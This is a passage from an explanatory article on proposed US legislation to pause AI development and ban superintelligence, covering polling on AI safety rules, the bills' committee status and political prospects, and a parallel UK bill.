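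Gallup asked a milder question in spring 2025 and got a larger majority. Of about 3,100 adults, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Supporters of nearly every AI bill in Congress could cite that result.

All of these polls predate the Hugging Face attack, so they may understate support today. None included a question about the drawbacks of a particular bill, such as a freeze on updates to a chatbot people already use, or a 20-year prison sentence. Abstract support for a pause would probably fall once opponents spent money publicizing those drawbacks. California's SB 1047 also began with wide support and lost some of it over a summer.

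### Prospects

The sponsors released their summary twenty days before the bill and tightened the definition in between, so outsiders had a short chance to react. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee after the election, and they will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original sponsors in the House, wants a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of her party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress. Even with the majorities Democrats won in November, they would need Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has ruled out mandatory licensing before release, which is a much smaller request than a pause. Sanders and Casar may mainly hope to influence what Democrats promise in the 2028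 presidential election.

Britain also has a prohibition bill. Alex Sobel, who proposed the data centre shutdown amendment, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that backbenchers' bills very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time.
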